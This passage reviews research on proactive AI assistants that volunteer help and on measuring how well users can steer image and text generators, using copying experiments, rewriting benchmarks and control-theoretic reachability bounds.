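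### Assistants that volunteer help

Several teams have compared generative assistants that volunteer help with assistants that wait for a request.

Two studies concern programming. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) had 18 programmers do three tasks, each with a different assistant. One assistant mostly answered requests. Another also stepped in uninvited. The third did too, but it displayed its own cursor and kept its conversations beside the relevant code. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional developers through five days of normal work. Their assistant offered advice after a vague request, a rejected AI edit, or a commit (saving a finished batch of changes to the project's history).

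The other two concern writing. In the first experiment in *AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026), 11 engineers each wrote two short stories, one with a chat assistant and one with an assistant that also prepared suggestions whenever they stopped typing for 20 seconds. *MindCopilot* (Fang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested four versions of a writing program with 30 people. One version waited for requests, and the other three proposed the next stretch of text without being asked.

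Volunteered help had mixed effects on output. Fang and colleagues found the largest gain. Editing took 31 to 33 minutes with volunteered suggestions and 46 minutes without. People also switched windows about half as often, which may account for some of the saving. Pu and colleagues found no difference in completion time, although participants described the uninvited help as more efficient. *Need Help?* (2024), another programming experiment, reports that three assistants that volunteered help raised the share of software tests passed by about 12 to 18 percent over a chat assistant. The tasks may explain the discrepancy. Participants in Pu and colleagues' experiment completed 50 of their 54 tasks, so better help could hardly have raised the success rate. The story writers rated their own expressiveness significantly higher with volunteered help, but they also had the chat assistant in that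 condition, so they had more help overall.

Both programming studies found that people dealt with volunteered help faster than with help they had requested. Pu and colleagues measured about 19 seconds per response for volunteered help and 34.5 for requested help, while Kuo and colleagues measured 45 and 101 seconds. Both teams suggest that volunteered help fitted the work better. But requested help may have taken longer because people ask for help with hard problems, while software offers it on easy ones. Kuo and colleagues also timed only suggestions that developers accepted or copied, so their figures exclude time spent on rejected ones.

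The evidence against unsolicited help is clearest for interruption. On a seven-point scale, programmers in Pu and colleagues' study rated disruption at 1.6 for the assistant that mostly waited, 4.6 for the one that stepped in, and 3.8 for the one that stepped in and showed its activity with a visible cursor. The last two ratings did not differ significantly (p = .13), so the cursor may or may not have helped.

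Timing mattered a good deal. Programmers welcomed comments after running their code. About a third of the disruptions came while they were writing new code, more than at any other stage. The developers in the field study took up 52 percent of offers made after a commit, but only 31 percent of those made after they rejected an edit. One developer compared an offer made after a rejected edit to an advertisement.

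Pu and colleagues found no significant difference in questionnaire ratings of control between the three assistants. In interviews, however, six of the 18 programmers described losing control, and one felt they were "fighting against the AI". Four, including one of those six, said they could still steer. Yoshida and colleagues also found no significant difference in control or ownership, but with 11 participants, a simple test would reliably detect only a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. One of their participants welcomed help with phrasing but felt that unrequested story themes invaded "my territory".

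To explain why ownership did not suffer more, Yoshida and colleagues hypothesize that a writer may feel obliged to use the answer to a prompt she labored over, but can throw away a suggestion that took her no effort. Nobody has tested this. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) takes the opposite view and advises designers to give help only on request, to preserve the writer's agency. Its evaluation used only requested suggestions, so it can't show which view is right.

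### How well software guesses the goal

Horvitz's rule depends on how accurately the system estimates $p$. If the true probability is 0.5 but the system estimates 0.8, then with the utilities above it will act, for an expected utility of 0.5, when asking would have given 0.75. Horvitz trained LookOut's estimator on about 1,000 messages but reports no figure for its accuracy. His problem was also fairly easy, since there was only one goal to detect and the email often contained a date.

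Yoshida and colleagues tested a harder case. They collected 152 moments at which 16 people writing stories reported being stuck, along with what the writer was trying to do each time: set a goal, generate ideas, organize them, put them into words, evaluate the draft or revise it. A language model that received the draft and a summary of recent typing identified the right activity 54 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 79 percent when the team merged the six activities into three groups.

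Those figures are less impressive than they look. The team estimated that generating ideas made up about 40 percent of the cases, and the group it belongs to about 65 percent, so a program that always guessed the most common answer would get the activity right about 40 percent of the time and the group about 65 percent. The model's instructions also included descriptions of typical behavior for each activity, which the team had drawn from the same 152 moments. However, the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and a current one might do considerably better.

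The writers in this test had already reported that they were stuck. A working assistant has to detect this itself, usually from a pause, which is a poor signal. Zhang and colleagues point out that a pause can mean the writer is concentrating, out of ideas or rereading. Programmers in Pu and colleagues' experiment said they were often thinking hardest during long pauses. In Yoshida and colleagues' data, the median pause before a report of being stuck was 12 seconds for people evaluating a draft and 76 seconds for people setting a goal, so no fixed delay suits both.

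The rate at which people take up volunteered help gives a rough estimate of how often they wanted it.

| Study | When or how the assistant stepped in | Share taken up |
|---|---|---|
| Pu and colleagues | All occasions | 53% |
| Kuo and colleagues | After a commit | 52% |
| | After a vague request | 46% |
| | After a rejected edit | 31% |
| Fang and colleagues | Using only the nearby text | 19% |
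| | Also using the writer's earlier responses | 22% |
| | Also adapting its own timing | 28% |

These rates are all well below 0.78, the threshold at which the system in the worked example should act without asking. The rates after a commit and after a vague request fall in the range where it should ask, and Kuo and colleagues' assistant did ask, by displaying a small notice that the developer could open or close. After a rejected edit, it should have waited. The thresholds depend on invented utilities, and people sometimes accept a suggestion just because it is there. Still, the general pattern supports offering help rather than imposing it.

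Even the best version of the writing program falls below the threshold for asking, but a suggested continuation interrupts less than a question because the writer can ignore it and keep typing. At an acceptance rate of 19 percent, and with the other utilities unchanged, a suggestion is worth making if the utility of an unwanted one is above about 0.91, compared with 0.7 in the worked example. A design can therefore succeed with poor guesses, as long as they barely interrupt the user. The adaptive version had the highest acceptance rate but saved no more time than the version that only remembered earlier responses.

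Fang and colleagues had language models continue 60 published articles from 1,688 points and automatically tested whether the author would have accepted each continuation. The best model passed about 24 percent of the time on scientific writing and 14 percent on creative writing. Scores rose toward the end of an article, when the author had committed to a direction.

Whether the system should act also depends on how narrowly it defines the user's goal. When the choir volunteer opens an image generator and types "winter concert", the probability that she wants a poster may be 0.9, but the probability that she wants a dark street with one lit window is tiny. In such cases, Horvitz advises doing less but doing it correctly, as LookOut did when it displayed a whole week. An image generator could do this by drawing several rough sketches before it finishes one. That would also help a volunteer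 who hasn't yet chosen between a solemn poster and a funny one. She has no settled goal for the system to estimate, and seeing the sketches may help her form one.

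## Steerability measured with human users

To measure whether people can get what they want from a generative model, a researcher first has to know what they want, and users may not have decided. Vafa and colleagues avoided this problem by giving people a goal. They showed them a picture that an image generator had made and asked them to reproduce it with the same generator. The experiment depends on separating the part of a user's loss that comes from the model's limits from the part that comes from the difficulty of directing it.

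### Two gaps

Let $X$ be the set of all possible outputs, such as every poster anyone could design, and $S_m$ the producible set of a model $m$. A reward function $r$ scores how well each output serves one purpose of one user. If the volunteer needs a poster this week and a birthday card next week, she has two reward functions.

The steering function $h(m, r)$ gives the output the user ends up with. It accounts for everything that happens between her wish and that output, including how well she writes prompts and how many attempts she makes.

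Write $r^*_A$ for the highest score of any output in a set $A$. The volunteer's total loss is the difference between the best imaginable poster and the one she gets, and it splits in two:

$r^*_X - r(h(m,r)) = [\,r^*_X - r^*_{S_m}\,] + [\,r^*_{S_m} - r(h(m,r))\,]$

The first bracket is the producibility gap, which would remain even if she steered perfectly. The second is the steerability gap, the difference between the best poster the model could have produced and the one she got.

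Suppose she scores posters out of 100, and her ideal poster would get the full 100.

| Generator | Best poster it can make | Poster she gets | Producibility gap | Steerability gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 | 5 | 35 |
| B | 75 | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| A after an upgrade | 99 | 60 | 1 | 39 |

She is ten points better off with B, although A can make much better posters. The upgrade to A widens its steerability gap by four points but leaves her no better or worse off. A steerability gap can therefore grow without making users worse off. The total matters to her, while the split is useful mainly to developers, because the two gaps have different remedies. Vafa and colleagues suggest that better training data or a different architecture could reduce the first gap, and better interfaces could reduce the second.

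A model's overall performance is an average over all the purposes people bring to it. Developers could judge a model just by comparing what it can produce with what people want if everyone steered perfectly. Otherwise, a model could be able to produce everything users want and still give every user a terrible result. Common measures of image generators, such as the Fréchet Inception Distance, would not detect this problem because they assess the pictures a model can generate and are computed without users.

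The average is also meaningful only if a point is worth the same to every user, since it adds the volunteer's 35 lost points to another user's 5.

### Copying the model's own pictures

Measuring the steerability gap directly would require knowing the volunteer's reward function and then searching billions of possible images for the one she would like best. Copying removes both difficulties. The researchers draw a goal image $x_g$ from the model and tell a participant to get as close to it as she can. That gives her the reward function

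$r(x) = -d(x_g, x)$

where $d$ is the distance between two images as other people judge it. The best possible score is zero, and the goal image itself earns it. Since the model has already made that image, the producibility gap is zero. The steerability gap is then $d(x_g, h(m,r))$, which is how far the participant's picture is from the goal. Having outsiders judge the distance also puts all participants on the same scale.

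A smaller experiment shows why the goal image has to be one the model generated. In *Enhancing AI Image-Generation*, Xie and Chen had 11 people use Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, to replicate 12 pictures by human artists. For each picture, a second model wrote a caption, and a participant edited it. Raters judged the image from the edited caption closer to the artist's picture than the image from the original caption in 9 cases out of 12. This suggests that editing helped, although chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15 percent of the time. But nobody knows whether Stable Diffusion XL could have produced those oil paintings and watercolors at all, so when a copy falls short, the cause could be either the model's limits or the user's difficulty steering it.

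When the goal image is one the model generated, every shortfall counts as a failure of steering. The participant may have described the image badly, the model's output may have failed to reflect part of a good description, or the random seed may have been unlucky.

The result also depends on who does the steering. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) compared 50 practicing artists with 50 or so laypeople of similar backgrounds. Both groups used the same image generator to replicate a reference picture, and the artists' copies were more faithful on average. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that two people with the same goal may steer differently, and treat $h$ as an average over users. A steerability score therefore describes a model, a steering mechanism and a group of users together, so the same model could score better with more practiced users.

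### Ten image generators

Vafa and colleagues tested ten image generators, including two versions of OpenAI's DALL-E and four of Stable Diffusion. They made each goal image by giving the model a caption from PixelProse, a collection of detailed image descriptions. Participants saw the image but not the caption. They had five attempts to reproduce it with text prompts, and saw each result before writing the next prompt. 277 people worked on 554 goal images and produced 2,770 pictures. A separate group gave 18,550 ratings.

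Raters judged how satisfied they would be with the participant's picture if they had been trying to make the goal image themselves. They said they would be dissatisfied 60 percent of the time. They chose "very unsatisfied" for 27 percent of the pictures and "very satisfied" for 10 percent.

Practice within a session helped only a little. Raters judged the fifth picture, made after four rounds of revision, closer to the goal than the first in 62 percent of cases, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. In the other 38 percent, they judged it further away.

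The team also tested whether the problem was the prompts or how the models handled them. Raters saw a participant's prompt beside the goal image and the image the prompt had produced, and chose which image the prompt described better. The table shows their answers for the last prompt, along with the improvement rates and DreamSim, an automatic similarity score that is higher when an image is closer to the goal.

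| Model | Average similarity | Fifth picture closer than first | Last prompt fits the goal better than its own picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photon-flash | .68 | 74% | 56% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | .65 | 69% | 61% |
| Flux-dev | .70 | 66% | 64% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | .67 | 66% | 68% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | .67 | 63% | 68% |
| Ideogram-v2-turbo | .66 | 61% | 70% |
| DALL-E 2 | .52 | 60% | 72% |
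| DALL-E 3 | .62 | 58% | 52% |
| Flux-1.1-pro-ultra | .66 | 54% | 55% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Large | .68 | 51% | 52% |

With only about 55 goals per model, most of the differences between neighboring rows mean little. The improvement rates have standard errors of four or five percentage points, so the bottom two models' rates are indistinguishable from chance.

The first two columns of figures measure different things. Stable Diffusion 3 Large has one of the highest similarity scores, but its pictures were fairly close to the goal from the beginning, and users made no detectable progress by revising their prompts. If control requires that the user's actions move the output toward her goal, the improvement rate is the better indicator.

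For first prompts, raters said 54 percent of the time that the prompt described the goal image better than it described the image the model generated. A model that drew exactly what the prompt described would score around 50 percent, because both images would fit the prompt and raters would have to guess. The standard error across ten models is about two points, so 54 percent is weak evidence that the models were ignoring instructions. The 62 percent figure for last prompts is much stronger evidence. Participants' descriptions had apparently improved faster than the models' pictures, perhaps partly because longer prompts contain more details for a model to miss.

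### Luck and blind rewriting

A user who makes five pictures can keep the best one, which need not be the last. Measured by DreamSim, participants' best pictures were on average 23 percent closer to the goal than their first. But some of that gain comes from picking the best of five, because even if the pictures differed only by luck, the best would be closer to the goal than the first 80 percent of the time.

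To estimate how much of the gain was luck, the researchers gave GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, the first prompt from each of 100 attempts to match a goal image and asked it for several "more detailed" variations. GPT-4o never saw the goal image or any of the participants' pictures. The researchers generated an image from each variation and kept the one closest to the goal. If none was closer than the participant's first picture, they counted the improvement as zero.

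This procedure achieved 52 percent of the human improvement with four blind rewrites, as many as the participants had, and 87 percent with twenty.

The increase from 52 to 87 is close to what chance alone would produce. If the first picture and all the rewritten ones are random draws from the same normal distribution, the expected gain is about 1.16 standard deviations from the best of four rewrites and about 1.89 from the best of twenty. The second gain is 1.6 times the first, compared with a reported ratio of 1.7.

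Even so, luck may explain only part of the 52 percent. The goal images came from detailed captions, so a longer prompt might produce a more similar picture even if its extra details were wrong. Rerunning the first prompt unchanged with new seeds would give a better estimate of the effect of luck. The procedure was also only partly blind, since the researchers used the goal to select the best image. In everyday use, the person would have to select it, as in the design with endless random retries.

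The same figures also show that people improved about twice as much as the blind procedure did with the same number of attempts, so they were not merely guessing. For the eight models that accept seeds, average similarity rose from .639 on the first attempt to .695 on the fifth, an increase of about 9 percent that is too large to be sampling error. This helps reconcile the study with another experiment in which people refined prompts to recreate a target image. *A Picture Is Worth a Thousand Prompts?* reports that refinement significantly improved the match by both human and automatic measures. An average improvement can be real but too small or erratic for an individual user to rely on.

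### Rewriting headlines

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller version of the test on five language models. They had each model rewrite news headlines in a particular style and tone, and used the rewritten headlines as goals. Participants saw the original and the goal, and had five attempts to write instructions that would turn one into the other. To prevent participants from dictating the goal, the instructions could not include words that appeared in the goal but not in the original. The study had 62 participants, 118 goal headlines and 2,030 ratings.

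Raters were "very satisfied" with about 17 percent of the headline results. The average rating was 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 4, slightly above the midpoint. The image results were lower and work out to about 2.2. Revision did not measurably improve the headlines, since raters found the last one closer to the goal than the first 47 percent of the time, with a standard error of three points.

One participant's attempts show how this can happen. The original headline was "What James Gandolfini's Son Learned Last Night", and the goal was "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The participant first asked for something that sounded like a skeptical scientific article, and the model's answer contained "Artistic Evolution" and "A Critical Examination". Over the next four attempts, the participant asked the model to be more artsy, sound less scientific,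 use fewer fancy words, and give the artist's full name. Each instruction fixed one thing and disturbed others. The last headline had the name but had lost both matching phrases.

This study is weaker evidence than the image study. A writer who wants the word "progeny" in a headline can normally type it. The ban was necessary to make the task possible, but it removed the easiest way of steering text and left people to hint at words they could see. The results are more relevant to qualities that users struggle to specify, such as tone.

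### Objections to copying

People rarely use an image generator to copy a picture they already have. Few people copy passages for a living either, but typing tests have them copy a set passage so that someone can count the errors. Some real image tasks are close to copying, such as drawing the same character again for the next page of a children's book.

But copying a picture requires more description than most users need to give. The volunteer's wish began as a few words, and many different streets with one lit window would satisfy it. Participants in the experiment had to describe every visible detail that might matter to a judge, so the 60 percent figure probably overstates how often ordinary users are disappointed. It could understate disappointment among people trying to recreate a half-remembered scene, since participants could look at the picture they were trying to copy.

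The choice of goals also affects the result. *The Steerability of Generative Models* (Bentley, 2025), an MIT thesis on the same framework, presents the aim as making everything a model can produce easily accessible, but users want some of those outputs more than others. The framework calls for an average over the purposes people actually have, whereas the experiment uses pictures made from PixelProse captions. If the pictures people want are easier to describe than those, the models are more steerable in practice than they were in the test.

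A deeper objection is that the framework assumes the user has a fixed goal from the start, when goals can form during use. Suppose the volunteer asks for a dark street, but the generator gives her a snowy square with a brass band and she decides she wants that instead. The picture might score 50 by her original reward function and 85 by her new one. Whether she steered well depends on which function a researcher uses, and the framework has no rule for choosing.

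The new score is right if she has found something she likes better, but misleading if she has given up and persuaded herself that the square will do. An observer can't tell these cases apart, and a satisfaction survey would count both as successes. A copying task at least rules out the second case, because the goal stays on the screen and other people judge the result.

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* distinguishes steering tasks from creative tasks. In steering tasks, users have a clear goal and there is an objective standard of success. In creative tasks, goals are open-ended, and improvement comes more from exploring and selecting than from precision. The paper places the work on steerability in the first group.

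That division is useful, but a single session often includes both. Once the volunteer has settled on the snowy square, she may want the band moved to the left and the date corrected, which are steering tasks. Designers can therefore learn something from the benchmark about the later part of creative work. It doesn't measure how well a tool supports the earlier part, when a few rough sketches may help more than an exact match to the user's instructions. *Expertise elevates AI usage* had participants do a second task, making an image as different as possible from the reference, and the artists did better at that as well, but the experimenters had still chosen the goal.

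Researchers could study changing goals more directly by having users describe what they want before they begin and again when they finish, then having strangers judge the final picture against both descriptions. If the picture fits only the second description, the researchers could offer the user another that fits the first. A user who takes the new picture had settled for less than she wanted, while one who keeps her own had probably changed her mind.

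The satisfaction ratings don't require an exact match, since a rater could be satisfied with an imperfect copy, and the improvement rate doesn't depend on how strict the raters are. But the goal image was still the standard, which some critics might consider too strict because the volunteer may not care about details such as which side of the street the window is on.

*ArtWhisperer* offers a more lenient measure, based on more than 50,000 prompts from a game in which players tried to match a target image. It defines steerability as the expected number of interactions needed to complete a task adequately. Users would understand this number, and it also reflects learning. A user whose chance of success stays at 10% needs ten attempts on average, while one whose chance starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points with each new attempt needs fewer than four. However, someone has to decide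 what "adequately" means, and a generous threshold could make almost any model look steerable.

Players of the game found many different prompts that led to similar images. Their prompts did not become less varied as their results improved, so success evidently did not require finding one correct wording.

As in ordinary use, participants in the study by Vafa and colleagues did not know the seed that had helped produce the goal image, so even the original caption would probably have given them a different picture. Letting people choose seeds helped little, with an average similarity to the goal of .674, compared with .672 without the choice. Steering improved when the researchers restricted the goal and the attempts to the same seed, which suggests that randomness did make steering harder, but this restriction also limited what the model could produce.

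The limit of five attempts seems close to what people will tolerate, according to a survey by Adobe, which sells image generators. Respondents expected a usable image after roughly four attempts, and most had given up by the seventh, as reported in PPC Land's *Adobe study: 91% of marketers abandon AI tasks due to bad prompts* (2026). A more patient user might eventually succeed.

### Models since 2024

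The two studies used only models from 2024 or earlier, and no one appears to have repeated the studies with 2026 models. The percentages should therefore not be applied to current products.

Newer image generators are probably better at drawing what a good prompt describes, which would lower the share of prompts that fit the goal better than the images they produce. They would help less when the prompt itself is at fault, because even a model that follows instructions perfectly cannot include a detail nobody mentioned. A new study could separate the two problems by giving each model both the participants' prompts and the original captions, with fresh seeds. The images made from the captions would show how close the model gets when the description is as good as the one that produced the goal. Any remaining difference between those images and the ones made from participants' prompts would come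 from what people leave out or get wrong.

A new study would also need stricter rules. Many current products accept pictures as well as text, so a participant could upload the goal image and ask for a copy. Researchers would have to forbid this, as they forbade using the words of the goal headline, or limit the test to goals that users cannot give the model directly.

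## Steerability computed from a model's inputs and outputs

Testing image generators on people, as Vafa and colleagues did, takes hundreds of participants and thousands of ratings, and each new model requires another round of testing. Replacing the user with a script takes less work. The script sends the model a request with a known goal, and a program measures how far the output is from that goal. This works only for goals that a program can measure, such as the length of a text or the number of cats in a picture.

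*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to measure how precisely language models rewrite a text after a single request. *GenCtrl*, by a team mostly from Apple, examines which results a user can bring about over a whole conversation, and whether that depends on how the conversation began.

### Texts as points on four scales

Suppose a teacher wants to make a reading passage harder for an older class without changing how formal it is. Chang and colleagues would describe the passage by its position on four scales, which make up their "goal-space."

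| Scale | What the program measures | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | Length of sentences and words, converted to a US school grade | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| Formality | Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, weighed against pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Lexical diversity | Average number of words before repetition passes a set limit | 44.8 | 128.5 |
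| Length | Number of words | 78 | 1,509 |

They chose the ends of each scale so that the middle 95 percent of 8,303 sample texts fell between 0 and 1. The formula for reading difficulty, the Flesch-Kincaid grade, shows how mechanical these measures are:

$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\dfrac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\dfrac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$

Let $z_0$ be the position of the original text, $z^*$ the goal and $\hat z$ the position of the rewritten text. The steering error is the distance between the goal and the result:

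$E = \|z^* - \hat z\|$

This error has one part along the direction of the requested change and another at right angles to it. If their lengths are $e_{\parallel}$ and $e_{\perp}$, then

$\text{miscalibration} = \dfrac{e_{\parallel}}{\|z^* - z_0\|}, \qquad \text{side-effect share} = \dfrac{e_{\perp}}{\|\hat z - z_0\|}$

Miscalibration measures how far the model overshoots or undershoots the requested change, relative to the size of the request. The side-effect share is the model's sideways movement divided by its total movement.

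The teacher's passage starts at 0.4 for both difficulty and formality. She wants to raise difficulty to 0.7, from about grade 7 to grade 10, and keep formality the same. The model returns a passage at 0.6 on both scales, so difficulty is 0.1 too low and formality is 0.2 too high.

- The steering error is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.22$.
- Miscalibration is $0.1/0.3 \approx 0.33$.
- The side-effect share is $0.2/\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.71$.

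The model made two thirds of the change she asked for, but it changed formality as much as difficulty. If it had returned the passage unchanged, the error would have been 0.3, with a miscalibration of 1 and no side effects. A low side-effect share may therefore mean only that the model changed very little.

The side-effect share is harder to interpret when a user requests several changes at once, because the formula can count a failure to make one of them as a side effect. Suppose the teacher wants difficulty and formality each raised by 0.3, and the model raises only difficulty, by 0.3. The side-effect share is again 0.71 because the text moved at 45 degrees to the requested direction, even though the model changed nothing that she wanted to keep.

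### Two thousand rewriting requests

For the main test, Chang and colleagues took 64 texts from sources such as news stories, Reddit posts and novels, and gave each text 32 goals, each requiring changes on three of the four scales. A template turned the goals into prompts such as "make this slightly more formal", with "slightly" for changes under 0.2 and "much" for changes over 0.5. Because these words are vague, the researchers rounded the goals and the results to the same coarse steps before comparing them.

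The test gave unusual goals the same weight as common ones. People often want a text to be longer and more formal, but rarely shorter and more formal. A test based on real conversations would contain few requests for shorter, more formal text and could miss a model's failure to handle them.

The median steering error was 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B, the newest of the large Llama models tested, and 0.429 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which did best. Choosing a random position on each scale gave an error of 0.770. A model that returned every text unchanged would be a more demanding baseline, with an error of roughly 0.65 to 0.7, judging by the range of changes requested and ignoring rounding. Measured against that baseline, even GPT-4.1 covered only about a third of the distance to the goal.

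Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Side effects improved much less. Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest median side-effect share in its family, 0.718, meaning that it made about as much unrequested change as requested change. Moving in a random direction in four dimensions would give a median of about 0.91.

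Each goal involved three changes, so part of that 0.718 must come from some changes being completed more fully than others. But Chang and colleagues also have clearer evidence of side effects. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B for a harder text without mentioning formality, it tended to make the text more formal too. Its median error was 0.404 when a request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when the request moved them in opposite directions, as a teacher might by asking for a harder text in a chattier style.

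### Better wording, more attempts and more training

Chang and colleagues tried three remedies on Llama 3.1 8B, starting with changes to the prompt. They told the model not to change anything else, gave it specific editing advice, or had it plan its edits before writing. Giving editing advice without the instruction against other changes reduced miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects remained severe with every prompt.

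Next they used best-of-N sampling, which generates several rewrites and keeps the one with the lowest error. As in the experiment with blind rewrites of image prompts, a program that knew the goal chose the best one. With four attempts, this small model had a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with a single attempt. The model can evidently produce better rewrites than it usually does. But each doubling of the number of attempts reduced the error by at most 0.031, so even 128 attempts could not have brought it below about 0.25.

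The third remedy was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often. For this remedy, the researchers simplified the task to two scales, difficulty and formality, and requested a change on only one of them, so any change on the other was a side effect. The table gives averages for new texts.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side-effect share |
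|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training reduced the error by 60 percent, almost entirely through better calibration. Side effects were low before training partly because the model changed the texts so little. It returned 13 percent of them word for word, and stopped doing so after training.

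After training, side effects were about equally common whether a request moved difficulty and formality in the same direction or in opposite directions. Chang and colleagues also cite this as evidence that training helped the model adjust the two scales independently. However, the gap closed mostly because the side-effect share for the easier requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while the share for the harder requests fell only from 0.330 to 0.317.

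The model had learned to lower the formality score by adding adverbs and interjections. When asked to make a news story less formal, it added many of them and replaced "thrust into the limelight" with "totally getting roasted". The additions lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which raised the measured difficulty from grade 9.9 to grade 12.6, although few teachers would give the rewrite to an older class as a harder text.

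### Conversations as a control process

Measuring steerability from a single request leaves out the corrections users often ask for after seeing the result. *GenCtrl* treats this exchange as an engineer would treat a machine with adjustable inputs. A conversation starts from $x_0$, such as an opening message. The user then supplies inputs $u_0, u_1, \ldots$, and after $t$ turns a program measures a property of the latest output, such as its formality, and records the value as $y_t$.

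The reachable set contains every value that some sequence of inputs can produce from one starting point:

$\mathcal R_t(x_0) = \{\,y : y_t = y \text{ for some } u_0, \ldots, u_{t-1}\,\}$

The controllable set contains the values that users can reach from all, or nearly all, starting points. The number $\alpha$ is the largest fraction of starting points that can be exceptions. If a user can get a five-letter answer from three out of four possible starting points, then five letters is in the controllable set when $\alpha$ is 0.25, but not when it is 0.1.

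Coverage is the share of the desired range that lies in the controllable set. It doesn't show whether users get what they ask for, because a model that answered every request with text of random formality would eventually produce every level and have complete coverage. The team therefore also measured calibration, which is how closely the output follows the request. They checked whether higher requests gave higher outputs, whether the relationship was linear, and how far the outputs were from the requested values on average.

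The team found high coverage without calibration when they asked image generators for pictures with a given color saturation. Two of the generators, FLUX-s and SDXL, covered the entire range, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. A user could get any level of saturation with enough attempts, but a request for a specific level would rarely produce it.

### How many conversations are enough

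No one can try every input from every starting point, so the method relies on sampling. It divides the range of values into $N$ bins and ignores bins that the sampled inputs hit with a probability below $p$. Any other bin escapes $m$ independent conversations with a probability of at most $(1-p)^m$, so the chance of missing at least one of the $N$ bins is at most $N(1-p)^m$. To keep that chance below $\delta_R$, each starting point needs

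$m \ge \max\!\left(N,\ \dfrac{\log(\delta_R/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$

conversations. The method repeats this for $k$ starting points and keeps only the values that it reached from all of them. If fewer than a share $1-\alpha$ of starting points can reach a value, that value survives with a probability below $(1-\alpha)^k$. This leads to a second bound:

$k \ge \dfrac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$

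Here $\epsilon$ limits how much of the estimated set may be wrong, and $\delta_C$ is the chance of exceeding that limit. Because all $k$ reachable sets also have to be right, the overall confidence is at least $(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k$.

Suppose a researcher divides formality into 10 bins and sets $p$, $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ to 0.1, $\delta_C$ to 0.05 and $\delta_R$ to 0.001. She needs 51 starting points ($\log(0.005)/\log(0.9) \approx 50.3$, rounded up) and 88 conversations for each ($\log(0.0001)/\log(0.9) \approx 87.4$, rounded up). The total is 4,488 conversations, and the overall confidence is $0.95 \times 0.999^{51}$, or about 90 percent. To detect bins that only one conversation in a hundred reaches, she would need 917 conversations per starting point.

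The bounds assume nothing about how a model works internally, so they apply to any model. But they can require more samples than necessary. In a check with Google's Gemma3-4B, the first bound required 104 samples when about 40 would have been enough.

The guarantee limits how many values the method wrongly includes, but not how many it wrongly leaves out. Suppose 95 percent of starting points can reach a certain value and the rest never can. That value belongs in the controllable set when $\alpha$ is 0.1. But with 51 starting points, the method keeps the value only if all 51 are among the 95 percent, which has about a 7 percent chance. According to a footnote in *GenCtrl*, the method never leaves out a value that belongs in the set, but this is true only of values that every starting point can reach. Low coverage may therefore be due to just one or two starting points that cannot reach some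 values.

### What small models could be steered to do

The team tested three language models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. They allowed five turns and set $\alpha$ to 0.1. After each miss, a script prompted the model with what had been requested and what it had produced. Without examples in the first prompt, none of the models covered the full range of formality, and all leaned toward formal text. The table shows coverage when the first prompt included five examples.

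| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality from 0 to 1 | Incomplete | Complete | Complete |
| An odd or an even number | Incomplete | Complete | Incomplete |
| A string of 1 to 10 characters | Under 80% | Under 80% | 80% |
| A sentence with a given average word length | 18% | 7% | 61% |

Success at one task was a poor predictor of success at another. Qwen3-4B could reach every level of formality but hardly any average word length, and it often produced stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. SmolLM3-3B usually gave an odd or even number as requested but still failed the test of controllability. The stubborn starting points described above may explain this failure, since the settings called for at least 57 starting points and a single stubborn one is enough to eliminate a value.

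The models often overshot the target, even though a script told them both the target and their latest score. Some conversations went well, such as one in which Qwen3-4B was asked for 25.65 percent formality. Its first attempt, a complaint about the weather, scored 12.27 percent, and its next, "i'm really fed up with the rain today", scored 25.24 percent. But when the target was 96.31 percent, it wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", which scored 99.64 percent. After being told that this was too formal, it barely changed the score by replacing "at once" with "immediately", then with "without delay", and then going back to "at once".

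The model could not run the scoring program, so it had to estimate how much a word would change the score. Examples helped Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B more than feedback did. With examples, these two models had higher coverage after one turn than after five turns without examples. Feedback helped SmolLM3-3B more than examples did.

The team compared versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, without examples. Coverage of the formality range rose steadily with model size, while calibration improved most between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and then leveled off. Even the 14-billion-parameter model was off by about 0.25 on average. The team compares this with an average error of one third for random formality, but a model that always wrote text of medium formality would also average 0.25. The correlation shows that the 14-billion-parameter model did respond to the requested formality,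 though not accurately.

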